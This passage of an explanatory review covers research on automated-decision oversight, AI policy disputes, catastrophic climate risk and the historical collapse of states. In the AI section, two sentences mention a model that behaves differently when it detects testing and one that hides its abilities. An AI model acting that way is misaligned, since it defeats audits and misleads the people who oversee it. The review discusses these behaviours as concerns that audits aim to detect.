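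Researchers have warned that the law may make a scapegoat of the person overseeing an automated system. If an employee has to approve 300 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds, which is too little time to check an applicant's records. If the system discriminates, the employee is formally responsible, while the company that set the pace may escape blame. Regulators could ask how much time, information and authority the employee has. Mathematics helps to distinguish between forms of human oversight, but only studies of people at work can show how often each one prevents a mistake.

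### Joining present and long-term concerns

The loan officer's problem interests both researchers who study present-day discrimination and those who fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. The two groups have often worked apart, and several people linked to AI:FAR have tried to bring them together. Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl of Oxford argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up separate questions: how advanced the technology is, when its effects will appear, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. Someone might worry, for example, that existing technology could cause an extreme disaster through an error in a military system.

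Maas and Charlotte Stix then suggested what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, both groups could support outside audits, one to find racial bias in hiring software and the other to learn whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The two sets of concerns are also causally linked. Whittlestone and Sam Clarke, another AI:FAR researcher, studied how AI less advanced than superintelligence could affect the long-term future by concentrating power, weakening cooperation between states or making it harder for people to find out what is true. For example, faked recordings might do moderate harm in each election but still leave a society less able to respond to a pandemic or a war.

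Researchers who work on present harms object that an alliance would be unequal. In a 2023 reply to an open letter about advanced AI, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts attention from workers and minorities whom AI companies already harm. Companies might welcome such talk because it makes their products sound powerful.

There is some evidence against the claim about attention. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about AI's immediate harms. But Gebru and colleagues were also concerned with how funders and governments spend money and time, which an experiment on public opinion cannot measure.

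People who expect a loss of control within a few years worry instead that cooperation may produce policies that suit everyone but do little about the worst danger. A test for biased hiring decisions would not detect a model that hides its abilities, and rules that take ten years to develop might arrive too late. A regulator with ten auditors would still have to divide them between employers that use hiring software and the companies that build the most advanced models, and the agreement Stix and Maas propose would give it no rule for doing so.

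## Evidence reviews and models of climate and ecological catastrophe

Heat beyond what the human body can bear would become a serious problem in some regions after about 7 °C of warming, and for most of the world's population after about 11 °C. The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century. If climate change or the loss of ecosystems causes a global catastrophe in the coming decades, it will probably do so indirectly, through failed harvests, wars and collapsing governments. CSER's researchers have tried to work out how that could happen, mostly by reviewing and combining other people's studies.

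### A chain through nature, food and politics

*Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues, 2021) compared research on catastrophic climate risk with research on nuclear war in the early 1980s. People had long feared that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but had only vague accounts of how until Carl Sagan and other scientists described a nuclear winter. Beard and colleagues thought climate research still lacked a similarly clear and credible mechanism. They proposed starting from a catastrophe and working backwards to the conditions that could produce it.

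People can live almost anywhere, so an environmental change would have to overcome their ability to adapt to be catastrophic. It might be too profound or too fast, require more coordination than governments can manage, or undermine attempts to adapt. Beard and colleagues doubted that warming would be profound or fast enough by itself, and concentrated on the other possibilities. They combined the classifications by Avin, Liu and their colleagues with planetary boundaries, nine limits that describe the fairly stable environment of the past 12,000 years. These include limits for climate and the health of ecosystems.

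The main example in "Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk" is a feedback loop called a "global systems death spiral". Warming damages ecosystems, so crops lose pollinators and fertile soil. Harvests become smaller or less reliable, and hunger makes conflict and state failure more likely. Governments that are fighting or falling apart stop protecting forests and fisheries, which damages ecosystems further and makes later harvests worse.

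The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Conflict and weak government are well-known causes of ecological damage. The effect of climate on conflict is less clear, because extreme weather seems to matter more than gradual warming, and the effect seems to be greater on small-scale violence than on war between states. Beard and colleagues cited an estimate that climate change could commit 15–37% of species to extinction by mid-century. That figure has many critics, and the United Nations' biodiversity panel estimated the share at risk to be 5% at 2 °C of warming and 16% at 4.3 °C. The ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza doubted that species loss could threaten civilisation, because nobody had shown how it would and other species often move in to replace those that disappear from an area.

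Some readers objected most strongly to the argument that warming would cause food shortages. Studies typically predict losses of up to 20% for major crops at 5 °C, whereas forecasts of farming progress suggest that yields will rise by 25–150% by 2050. A 20% loss would cancel a 25% gain, but after a 150% gain, yields would still be double today's. The authors replied that they were more worried about sudden shocks than about average yields. This is a fair distinction, since even if average yields rise, there could still be famine if several large exporters lost their harvests at once.

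### The case for studying the worst outcomes

Beard and Kemp (2024) point out in *Existential Change* that climate change is one of the most thoroughly studied global risks. Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* that this research neglects the worst outcomes. They defined extreme climate change as warming of at least 3 °C by 2100. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about 2 billion people today, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. A loss of one tenth would be a "decimation". They admitted that these thresholds were partly arbitrary, but researchers can check whether a scenario meets them. Kemp (2023) later dismissed the common question of whether climate change is an existential threat as "not sensible", and noted that climate is hard to separate from other ecological limits.

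Part of the evidence of neglect comes from counting words. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of each level of warming in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Relative to how likely each level was, they found far too many mentions of 1.5 °C and 2 °C and far too few of 3 °C and above. They exaggerated the likelihood of the extremes by using a wider range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide than newer estimates give, though the central value had hardly changed. In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues found that the emphasis had moved towards lower temperatures since the IPCC's fifth assessment. Kemp worked on both counts, so they do not independently confirm his argument.

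A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health gives more direct support. Only 189 of them, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine, migration and conflict. Kemp and colleagues suggested that this gap exists because governments had asked scientists about the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, scientists avoid sounding alarmist, and it is difficult to study how one disaster leads to another.

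"Climate Endgame" also argues that governments need to know the worst cases to make good decisions. It mentions the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. Suppose one policy costs 2% of national income, while another costs nothing but leaves a 1% chance of losing half of that income. The second policy has an expected loss of 0.5%, so a government comparing averages would choose it. A government using minimax would compare 2% with 50% and choose the first. Because the rule ignores probability, an impossible scenario might determine the policy if researchers wrongly included it among the possible outcomes.

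*Climate Endgame* proposed four lines of research:

- **Extreme states of the Earth.** Scientists would study very high warming over centuries, including feedbacks that could add to it. One model suggests that the West Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible loss at about 2 °C. At 6–9 °C, melting in East Antarctica could eventually raise the sea by more than 40 metres.
- **Mass death and illness.** Health researchers would apply their models to higher temperatures and longer periods, and include combinations such as a cyclone that cuts off electricity just before a deadly heatwave.
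- **Fragile societies.** This research would cover the ways in which political responses, such as bans on food exports, could make the first disaster worse.
- **Integrated assessments.** Researchers would combine the results and test them against a standard set of catastrophes, perhaps by adapting models of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Citizens would then help to decide what to do.

Kemp and colleagues asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject none of its 14 earlier special reports had covered. They also suggested a treaty under which states would accept stronger commitments if early warning signs of an abrupt change appeared.

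### Heat, famine, conflict and disease

Kemp and colleagues expected famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes to cause most of the deaths. Their figures for famine give a 7% chance, at 2 °C of warming, that production in the four leading maize regions falls by more than 10% in a given year, and an 86% chance at 4 °C. If years are independent, a 7% annual chance makes at least one such loss slightly more likely than not within a decade. How many people would starve depends on food stocks, other crops and whether countries keep trading.

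The best-known estimate in *Climate Endgame* is that around 2 billion people could be living in extreme heat by 2070, defined as an average annual temperature above 29 °C. About 30 million people live in such places today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The estimate combines nine climate models with a population forecast to find where people and extreme heat would overlap.

The estimate uses SSP3-7.0, one of climate scientists' shared emissions scenarios. "SSP3" is a storyline of regional rivalry and weak cooperation, and "7.0" is the extra heating by 2100 in watts per square metre. The scenario produces 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070. The population forecast follows the same storyline, in which the population of many poor countries grows quickly. Fewer people would live in such heat if emissions were lower or population growth were slower.

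In the disaster formula, the figure of 2 billion measures exposure, not deaths. An office worker in a rich Gulf city has air conditioning and imported food, while a farmer in the Sahel has to work outdoors and may also lose the crop. Kemp and colleagues therefore compared the heat map with an index of unstable states and found a large overlap. They acknowledged that the index showed instability in 2021, which may be a poor guide to 2070.

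Kemp and colleagues also marked on their map the capitals of nuclear states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. A hot, unstable country with nuclear weapons might be more likely to fight its neighbours or lose control of its arsenal, but the map gives no estimate of either risk. Warming can spread disease by widening the range of the animals that carry it, and an epidemic can damage an economy, as Covid-19 did. They were also concerned about recovery. A country might cope with a hotter climate in peacetime but be unable to rebuild its farming in that climate after a nuclear war.

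### The dispute over plausible futures

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, accepted that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that scientists had neglected them. They counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the most extreme scenario, SSP5-8.5, and its predecessor made up about half of all scenario mentions in the recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They considered both scenarios implausible. They also considered SSP3-7.0 implausible, because it assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy.

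They preferred SSP2-4.5 as a high but plausible case. The IPCC gives a very likely range of 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100 for this scenario, and studies estimate that this much warming would reduce world output by about 2% to 15%. Even in the poorest of the shared socioeconomic pathways, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100, so a 15% loss would still leave it more than 70% higher than at the start.

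Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argued that counting scenarios was a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. The objection is reasonable, because a biologist can use an extreme emissions scenario such as SSP5-8.5 to predict a butterfly's range without asking whether governments would survive. The two sides could both be right, since scientists may well have used extreme emissions too often as an input while doing little work on social collapse.

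The reply conceded that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 looked unlikely. But the same temperatures could still occur if the climate responded more strongly than expected, or if moderate emissions continued for longer. Kemp and colleagues also objected that their critics treated catastrophe and high warming as the same thing. They listed five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each had an independent 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it altogether would be

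0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.95

and the risk would be about 5%. This calculation assumes that a bad outcome at any one of the five points is enough. If a catastrophe needed bad outcomes at all five, the same figures would give 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one chance in ten billion. The truth is probably somewhere between, since high emissions do little harm unless the climate responds to them, and one bad outcome often makes the next more likely. The 99% is also only an illustration, not an estimate of the danger.

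Burgess and colleagues warned that fear of catastrophe has led to cruel or rash policies. They cited China's one-child policy, which followed mistaken predictions of overpopulation, and Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers in 2021. Kemp and colleagues replied that warnings of nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament. Each side chose cases that suited it, and neither compared how governments usually respond to such warnings. Burgess and colleagues also cited an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey cannot show whether their distress came from research on the worst cases or from disasters and governments' failure to prevent them.

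*From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, 2022) shared the worry about hopelessness, though it agreed that much climate science underestimates the danger. It called for more research with communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for trust and large enough to make a difference. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp and colleagues answered that local democratic action and the study of extreme risks are compatible. Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher, pointed to decades of relevant work in his field and said that *Climate Endgame* used the idea of tipping points uncritically. *Reply to Kelman* agreed that the older research was useful but said that little of it had considered human extinction, and it defended the research on tipping points.

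### The new scenarios of 2026

Climate scientists have since revised the scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy is cheaper, more countries have climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. According to Pielke, total emissions in the final version of the new high scenario are less than half those in SSP5-8.5.

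*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the model's results.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Warming by 2100 | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Rapid growth on fossil fuels | 4.7 °C | Not given |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | Regional rivalry and no climate policy | 3.7 °C | Not given |
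| High (new) | Governments abandon current policies | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4 °C) | About 60% |
| Medium (new) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9 °C) | About 25% |

These results support Burgess and colleagues' argument about emissions. Even the new high scenario is cooler in 2100 than the one used for the estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat. Under current policies, the world would reach 2.8 °C of warming only near the end of the century, about 30 years later than *Climate Endgame* assumed for its map.

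But the results also support Kemp and colleagues on the range of possible temperatures. The model's central estimate is 3 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with a 90% range of 2.0–5.1 °C, so the upper end is about twice as far from the centre as the lower end. Under current policies, the chance of passing 4 °C is about 3% by 2100 but about 25% by 2150, so a study that stops in 2100 misses most of that risk.

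The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate catastrophism, has claimed that most worst-case estimates for the end of the century are now 3 °C of warming or less. It also notes in *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* that deaths from extreme weather, as a share of population, have fallen by a factor of 25 or more over the past century. The temperature claim does not fit the new high scenario. The fall in deaths is good evidence that richer and better-prepared societies are less vulnerable, although that century had no worldwide harvest failure from warming.

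Another weakness is that every row of the table leaves out climate damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that their scenarios omit it so that other researchers can calculate it afterwards. The income growth that Burgess and colleagues cite comes from storylines built in the same way. The forecast may be sound at 2.5 °C of warming, but it is least reliable for the hottest futures, where droughts or wars could slow the growth that is supposed to protect people.

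### A diagram of warming, hunger and collapse

In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, first published in 2021, Catherine Richards of CSER and the engineers Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood used a causal loop diagram to trace in detail how warming might lead to hunger and then to the collapse of societies.

Such a diagram consists of quantities connected by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities change in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they change in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to where they began form a loop. A loop reinforces a change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and counteracts it if the number is odd, as when farmers respond to high food prices by planting more and prices fall again.

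Richards and colleagues reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data on the world since 1990. No modern society had collapsed as some ancient ones did, so they looked for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration instead. They drew a diagram for each study and merged them into one with 39 quantities, 105 arrows and about 32,000 loops.

A drought can set off one of these loops by reducing food production, which raises food insecurity. Food insecurity makes conflict more likely, and conflict worsens food insecurity by keeping farmers out of their fields and lorries off the roads. The arrows between food insecurity and conflict both have plus signs, so hunger and violence can keep reinforcing each other after the drought ends.

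The diagram cannot show how large this effect would be. Suppose the drought leaves 2 million people hungry and each round of conflict adds a fraction *g* of the number added in the round before. If *g* is below 1, the total is

2 million ÷ (1 − *g*)

That is 4 million people if *g* is 0.5, and 20 million if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, hunger keeps spreading until something outside the loop, such as food aid or a ceasefire, stops it. All three cases have the same arrows and signs, but only the last is the kind of death spiral that Beard and colleagues feared.

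The diagram also omits how long each step takes and the point at which hunger leads to war. Thick arrows mark links that many researchers have studied, which may just be the links with the best data. For example, almost half of the 41 studies concerned conflict, for which good databases exist. None of the studies connected starvation, conflict deaths or emigration to the collapse of a whole society, so the last step remains a hypothesis.

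Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, built a computer model to quantify the risk of famine from warming in different countries. They started from World3, the model behind the book *The Limits to Growth*. World3 treats the world as a single unit, with no trade or migration between countries. Their scenario, which they call artificial, has warming of 8–12 °C or more by 2100, far above the range in the new high scenario. This makes it similar to a stress test. The model can help to identify which food supplies might fail first, but its death tolls are not forecasts.

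### Foods for a damaged world

Diversifying the food supply could make a bad harvest less likely to cause hunger. In 2021 Asaf Tzachor, Richards and Lauren Holt proposed growing "future foods" in closed, modular units that keep out bad weather, pests and disease. CSER lists their candidates as the microscopic algae spirulina and chlorella, insect larvae, protein from fungi, and seaweeds such as sugar kelp. Communities could run small local units and rely less on international supply chains, according to a summary by TABLE, which publishes guides to debates about food.

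People may not want to eat fly larvae, so the researchers suggested grinding the larvae into pasta, burgers and energy bars, the University of Cambridge reported. The announcement put the number of undernourished people at more than 690 million. Giving each of them 50 grams of protein a day would take about 12.6 million tonnes a year. Governments or companies would need to build a very large industry before a crisis, while ordinary food is cheaper and few customers want the alternative.

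Closed units also create new weaknesses. Algae tanks need pumps, nutrients and often electric light, and insects and fungi need feed. The units could keep producing through a drought or a locust plague, but a long power cut might stop them while crops in ordinary fields kept growing. Seaweed farms are usually in open water, so they lack the protection of a sealed building. Future foods would be most useful alongside ordinary farming, because the two are likely to fail for different reasons.

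### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. Melting ice, for example, exposes darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. *Climate Endgame* relied on such feedbacks to argue that moderate emissions could still lead to disaster. Newer evidence has strengthened that part of the argument.

In October 2025, 160 authors from 23 countries assessed the research for *Global Tipping Points* (2025) and concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, putting hundreds of millions of livelihoods at stake. The report estimates the threshold at 1.2 °C of warming, within a range of 1.0–1.5 °C, according to the Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached*. At 1.4 °C, warming is above the central estimate but within the range, so the reefs have probably passed the tipping point. The Global Challenges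 Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the reefs may stop functioning as ecosystems within a decade.

The other systems matter more for a global catastrophe. Parts of the polar ice sheets may already have tipped, which would eventually raise sea levels by several metres. Combined with deforestation, less than 2 °C of warming could cause widespread dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, is also at risk of collapse below 2 °C of warming. Its collapse would bring severe winters to north-western Europe and threaten food and water supplies around the world.

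All of these thresholds lie below the 2.9 °C that current policies would produce, and below the bottom of the 2.1–3.5 °C range that Burgess and colleagues considered plausible. The abrupt changes that worried Kemp and colleagues therefore remain possible even if SSP5-8.5 is ruled out. However, "at risk" does not mean that a collapse is likely, and the slowest changes would leave time to adapt. An ice sheet can take centuries to melt, while a change in ocean currents could affect harvests much sooner.

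The report's main conclusions don't include a death toll. The loss of the reefs would be a disaster for many coastal communities, but it would not come close to killing a tenth of humanity. To show that a collapse of the Atlantic currents could kill that many people, researchers would still have to estimate the lost harvests, the remaining food stocks and the response of governments, much as *Climate Endgame* proposed. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, which led the 2025 report, was a co-author of *Climate Endgame*.

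Governments can reduce some of the danger without waiting for global emissions to fall. Less overfishing and pollution would help reefs survive, and less deforestation would make the Amazon more resilient. Technology can have tipping points too, when growing sales of solar panels or electric cars lower the price and attract more buyers. Cheap renewable energy is one reason scientists abandoned their highest emissions scenario. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference in projected warming between that scenario, SSP5-8.5, and current policies, and that the rest is there because the scenario was never very likely.

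## Historical data on societal collapse

Richards and her colleagues looked for modern data linking hunger to the collapse of a whole society and found none, so anyone studying actual collapses has to turn to history. Researchers linked to CSER have compiled the lifespans of several hundred states and used equations to model the fall of Easter Island and Rome. One of them, Luke Kemp, has argued in a popular book that inequality makes societies fragile.

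### What counts as a collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. According to Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023), researchers in practice look for the loss or steep decline of things such as central government, specialised work, monuments and long-distance trade.

Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses a stricter definition of societal collapse. He applies the term only when a government fails, an economy breaks down, and a large part of the population dies, all together and fairly quickly, and the loss lasts.

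A third approach is to record when a state ended, for whatever reason. The three give different answers for the same events.

| Event | Did a state end? | Was it a societal collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome changes from a republic to an empire | Yes, if a new form of government counts | No |
| A warlord replaces a Chinese dynasty | Yes, if a new ruling family counts | No |
| The Great Depression of the 1930s | No | No, only an economic collapse |
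| Somalia loses its central government in 1991 | Yes | Probably not, since daily life later improved in many ways |
| Mycenaean Greece falls, around 1200 BC | Yes | Yes: government, writing and monuments disappeared, and the population fell |

ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) describes a continuing debate about how bad even the fall of the western Roman empire was, with much evidence that language, religion and literature carried on. Kemp adds that how bad it was depended on where a person lived. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen towns, coins and soldiers disappear by the age of 60, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

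### Do states become more fragile with age?

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), named after the Greek god of doom, takes the third approach. It defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by force. Kemp and an assistant, Oscar Rousham, combined older surveys of empires, an encyclopedia and two large databases, including the Seshat databank of past societies. The dataset covers more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties to 2021.

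MOROS leaves out 30 societies, including the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Easter Island, because experts disagreed about the dates or about whether a state had existed at all. It therefore omits several of the most famous collapses, though it includes many events that nobody would call a collapse.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and three colleagues used the data to ask whether old states are more likely to end than young ones. They analysed 324 states from MOROS that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and 291 from Seshat.

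The method, survival analysis, comes from research on human deaths and machine failures. Researchers take all the states that reached a given age and calculate what share ended soon afterwards. The table shows two imaginary groups of 1,000 states. In the "ageless" group, 20% of the surviving states end in every 50-year period. In the "ageing" group, the risk starts at 10%, rises to 40% and stays there.

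| Age in years | Ageless states still standing | Ageing states still standing | Risk to an ageing state in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50 | 800 | 900 | 20% |
| 100 | 640 | 720 | 30% |
| 150 | 512 | 504 | 40% |
| 200 | 410 | 302 | 40% |
| 250 | 328 | 181 | 40% |

Plotting either column of survivors against age gives a survival curve. The ageless curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, while the ageing curve falls gently at first and then steepens. The number of states that end at each age is a misleading measure of risk. In the ageing group, 216 states end between the ages of 100 and 150 and only 121 between 200 and 250, but the risk is higher in the later period because those 121 come from far fewer surviving states.

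The real states resembled the ageing group. Their risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). That is why almost nobody lives past 100, while a few states have lasted a thousand years. The pattern in states remained when the researchers excluded dynasties, which often end in quarrels over the succession. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no ageing, but it was much smaller and stopped at AD 600.

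Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is an easily misread popular version of this result. The risk stops rising when a state reaches 200 years, but the average lifespan of a state is 326 years, as Kemp reports in his book.

Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two datasets is weaker confirmation than it seems. The dates are also uncertain. Counting from the division of Rome in 395, the Byzantine Empire lasted 1,058 years if it ended with the Ottoman conquest of Constantinople in 1453, but 809 years if it ended with the crusaders' sack of the city in 1204. Some would date its end to the seventh century, when it lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates. The researchers used both the earliest and the latest credible dates in such cases. But Kemp notes that historians seldom say what they mean by the end of a state, so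 the end dates for two states may not mark the same kind of event.

Missing records are a more serious problem, because a state that lasted ten years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted 300. If historians had overlooked half of the 200 ageless states that ended within 50 years, the data would show 100 of 900 states ending in that period. That is a risk of 11%, followed by 20% in every later period, so young states would look safer than they were. Kemp's criteria could have the same effect. He required institutions that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, which might exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death. Such gaps could easily explain a low risk in the first few decades, but they would not so easily explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

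Kemp also found that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, less than half the average for all states, and concludes that the largest states are more fragile. Missing records might also affect this comparison, because a small kingdom that lasted only 20 years may have left no trace, while historians remember a vast empire that lasted as long.

The levelling-off also has more than one possible explanation. If some states are sturdy from the start and others are weak, most of the weak ones end early. The average risk among the survivors can then stop rising even if each one is still growing more fragile.

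Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or exploitative institutions could weaken a state over time, but lifespans alone cannot show which of these was responsible. Kemp cites other evidence of ageing in a BBC article that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Before crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, the population of Pueblo maize farmers in the American south-west took longer to recover from shocks such as drought. The populations of Europe's first farmers, thousands of years earlier, also recovered more slowly just before they collapsed. Recovery times measure fragility more directly than lifespans do, though this evidence covers only two groups of farming societies.

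### Sabin Roman's models of past societies

A mathematical model can test whether a proposed cause would be enough to produce a collapse. Roman began this work at the University of Southampton and had moved to CSER by 2019. By May 2026 he was at both CSER and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia (Roman 2026, *Modelling the collapse of complex societies*).

His model of Easter Island, in Roman, Bullock and Brede's *Coupled societies are more robust against collapse* (2016), follows three quantities: the population *x*, natural resources such as trees and crops *y*, and the stock of goods people have made or stored *z*. Three equations give the yearly change in each:

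change in *x* = (*b* − *d* e<sup>−*z*/(*ρx*)</sup>) *x*

change in *y* = *ry*(1 − *y*/*K*) − *αxy*

change in *z* = *αxy* − *sx*(1 − e<sup>−*z*/(*ρx*)</sup>)

In the first equation, *b* is the birth rate (0.2% a year) and *d* is the highest death rate (1.2%). Stored goods lower the death rate, and *ρ* sets how much each person needs for this to matter. In the second, resources regrow at a rate *r* towards a maximum *K*, while people harvest them. The extraction rate *α* is the share of resources one person can harvest in a year. In the third, everything people harvest becomes goods, and each person consumes up to *s* units a year.

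The model starts in the year 400 with 1,100 people, 12,000 units of resources and no stored goods. It then runs through the following stages:

1. With nothing in store, the population shrinks by 1% a year. But each person can harvest 0.012 units a year and needs only 0.004, so stores build up quickly.
2. Once stores pass about 0.18 units per person, births exceed deaths. The population grows slowly for centuries, and more people harvest more resources.
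3. When resources fall below about 4,000 units, a person can no longer harvest 0.004 units a year. People start to live off their stores, which hide the shortage and allow the population to keep growing for a time.
4. The stores run down, deaths overtake births and the population falls steeply from a peak of about 10,000, around the year 1600.

The population repeatedly booms and crashes if the extraction rate is above a critical value, and eventually settles at a steady level if the rate is below it. The island's rate in the model was about 29% above the critical value, so harvesting a little over a fifth less per person would have prevented the cycle.

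Roman and colleagues then added a second island and let people, goods and resources move between the two. If one island had 10,000 people and the other 5,000, about 500 would move each year. A wider range of extraction rates became sustainable, because an island with a low rate could support one with a high rate. But in the equations, nothing would flow between two islands in exactly the same condition, and each would crash as if it were alone.

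The model closely matched the archaeological record that its designers used, but that record is now in doubt. Scientific American describes radiocarbon dates from 11 of the island's stone platforms, which indicate that people were still building them after Europeans arrived in 1722. According to research reported by Binghamton University, the island never had more than a few thousand people before then, and its population was growing. However, Lima, Gayo and colleagues compared population models with radiocarbon dates and estimated that the population had declined at times.

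The model could fit either history. If each person harvested a quarter less than Roman and colleagues assumed, the modelled population would eventually settle at about 3,400, with no repeated collapse. The model shows how overuse of resources could destroy a society, but only archaeology can establish whether that happened on the island. Roman and colleagues say that they did not set out to explain the island's collapse in full, and that rats and contact with Europeans may have contributed.

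Roman's later models cover the Maya, imperial China and Rome. In *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire* (2019), Roman and Palmer linked the army's size, the empire's area and the silver content of its coins. They concluded that Rome could probably have lasted several centuries longer if it had stopped debasing its coins and cut its army and territory under Marcus Aurelius, who ruled from 161 to 180.

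The model does not provide enough support for this advice. Roman and Palmer noticed that smooth waves fitted the historical data well and derived most of their equations from those waves, so a good match between the model and the data was to be expected. In the model, poorer coins make the army shrink. History & Policy (2006) argues almost the reverse, that Rome debased its silver to pay for a larger army, which it needed after the Sassanian dynasty created a rival superpower to the east in the 230s. According to a version of the argument on History News Network, farming in most of the empire peaked in the fourth century, just before the western half fell.

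Cliodynamics is the mathematical study of history and also the name of a journal. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* highlights a test by Kondor and Turchin of whether exhausted soil could have caused the booms and busts of early farming populations. They concluded that it could not. A failed model like this can be more informative than a successful one, because a model with several adjustable numbers can fit many histories. If no reasonable numbers reproduce the record, researchers can rule out the cause.

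### The argument of *Goliath's Curse*

Kemp worked at CSER when he led the *Climate Endgame* paper in 2022. By 2024 he was at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in the United States and kept only an affiliation with CSER. CSER listed him among its former staff in January 2025, but Penguin's page for the August 2025 edition of *Goliath's Curse* calls him a research associate at the centre.

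In the book, Kemp replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that such societies tend to undermine themselves. Rulers and the rich take a growing share from everyone else and compete with one another for power. Ordinary people become poorer and less willing to defend the system, and the land may become degraded. A drought, epidemic or invasion it might once have survived can then cause the society to collapse. Kemp cites an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the maximum possible.

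His opening example is Cahokia, near modern St Louis. It grew into a city of 10,000–15,000 people after about 1050, with a priestly elite who practised human sacrifice. Half the population had gone within 50 years of the first signs of trouble, and people eventually abandoned the whole region.

If a state mainly exploited its people, its fall could help them. Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant deaths by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. On most measures the country had also improved relative to Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti, though school enrolment and adult literacy got worse.

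These figures compare life under Barre with life ten years later and leave out the years between. War and famine in the early 1990s killed a very large number of Somalis, who are not counted in statistics about people alive in 2001. Somalis could also import food and medicine and receive money from relatives abroad, because the rest of the world was still functioning.

Kemp compares the writings of ancient Egypt's elite with the graves of the poor. After the Old Kingdom fell, around 2181 BC, a governor called Ankhtifi claimed that people in the south were so hungry that they ate their children. The writer of another text complained that poor men now owned beds and tombs. Archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation, while the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more common. This is a good reason to distrust elite laments, but the richer tombs show only that some commoners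 did well, since people who starved or fled may have left no graves to find.

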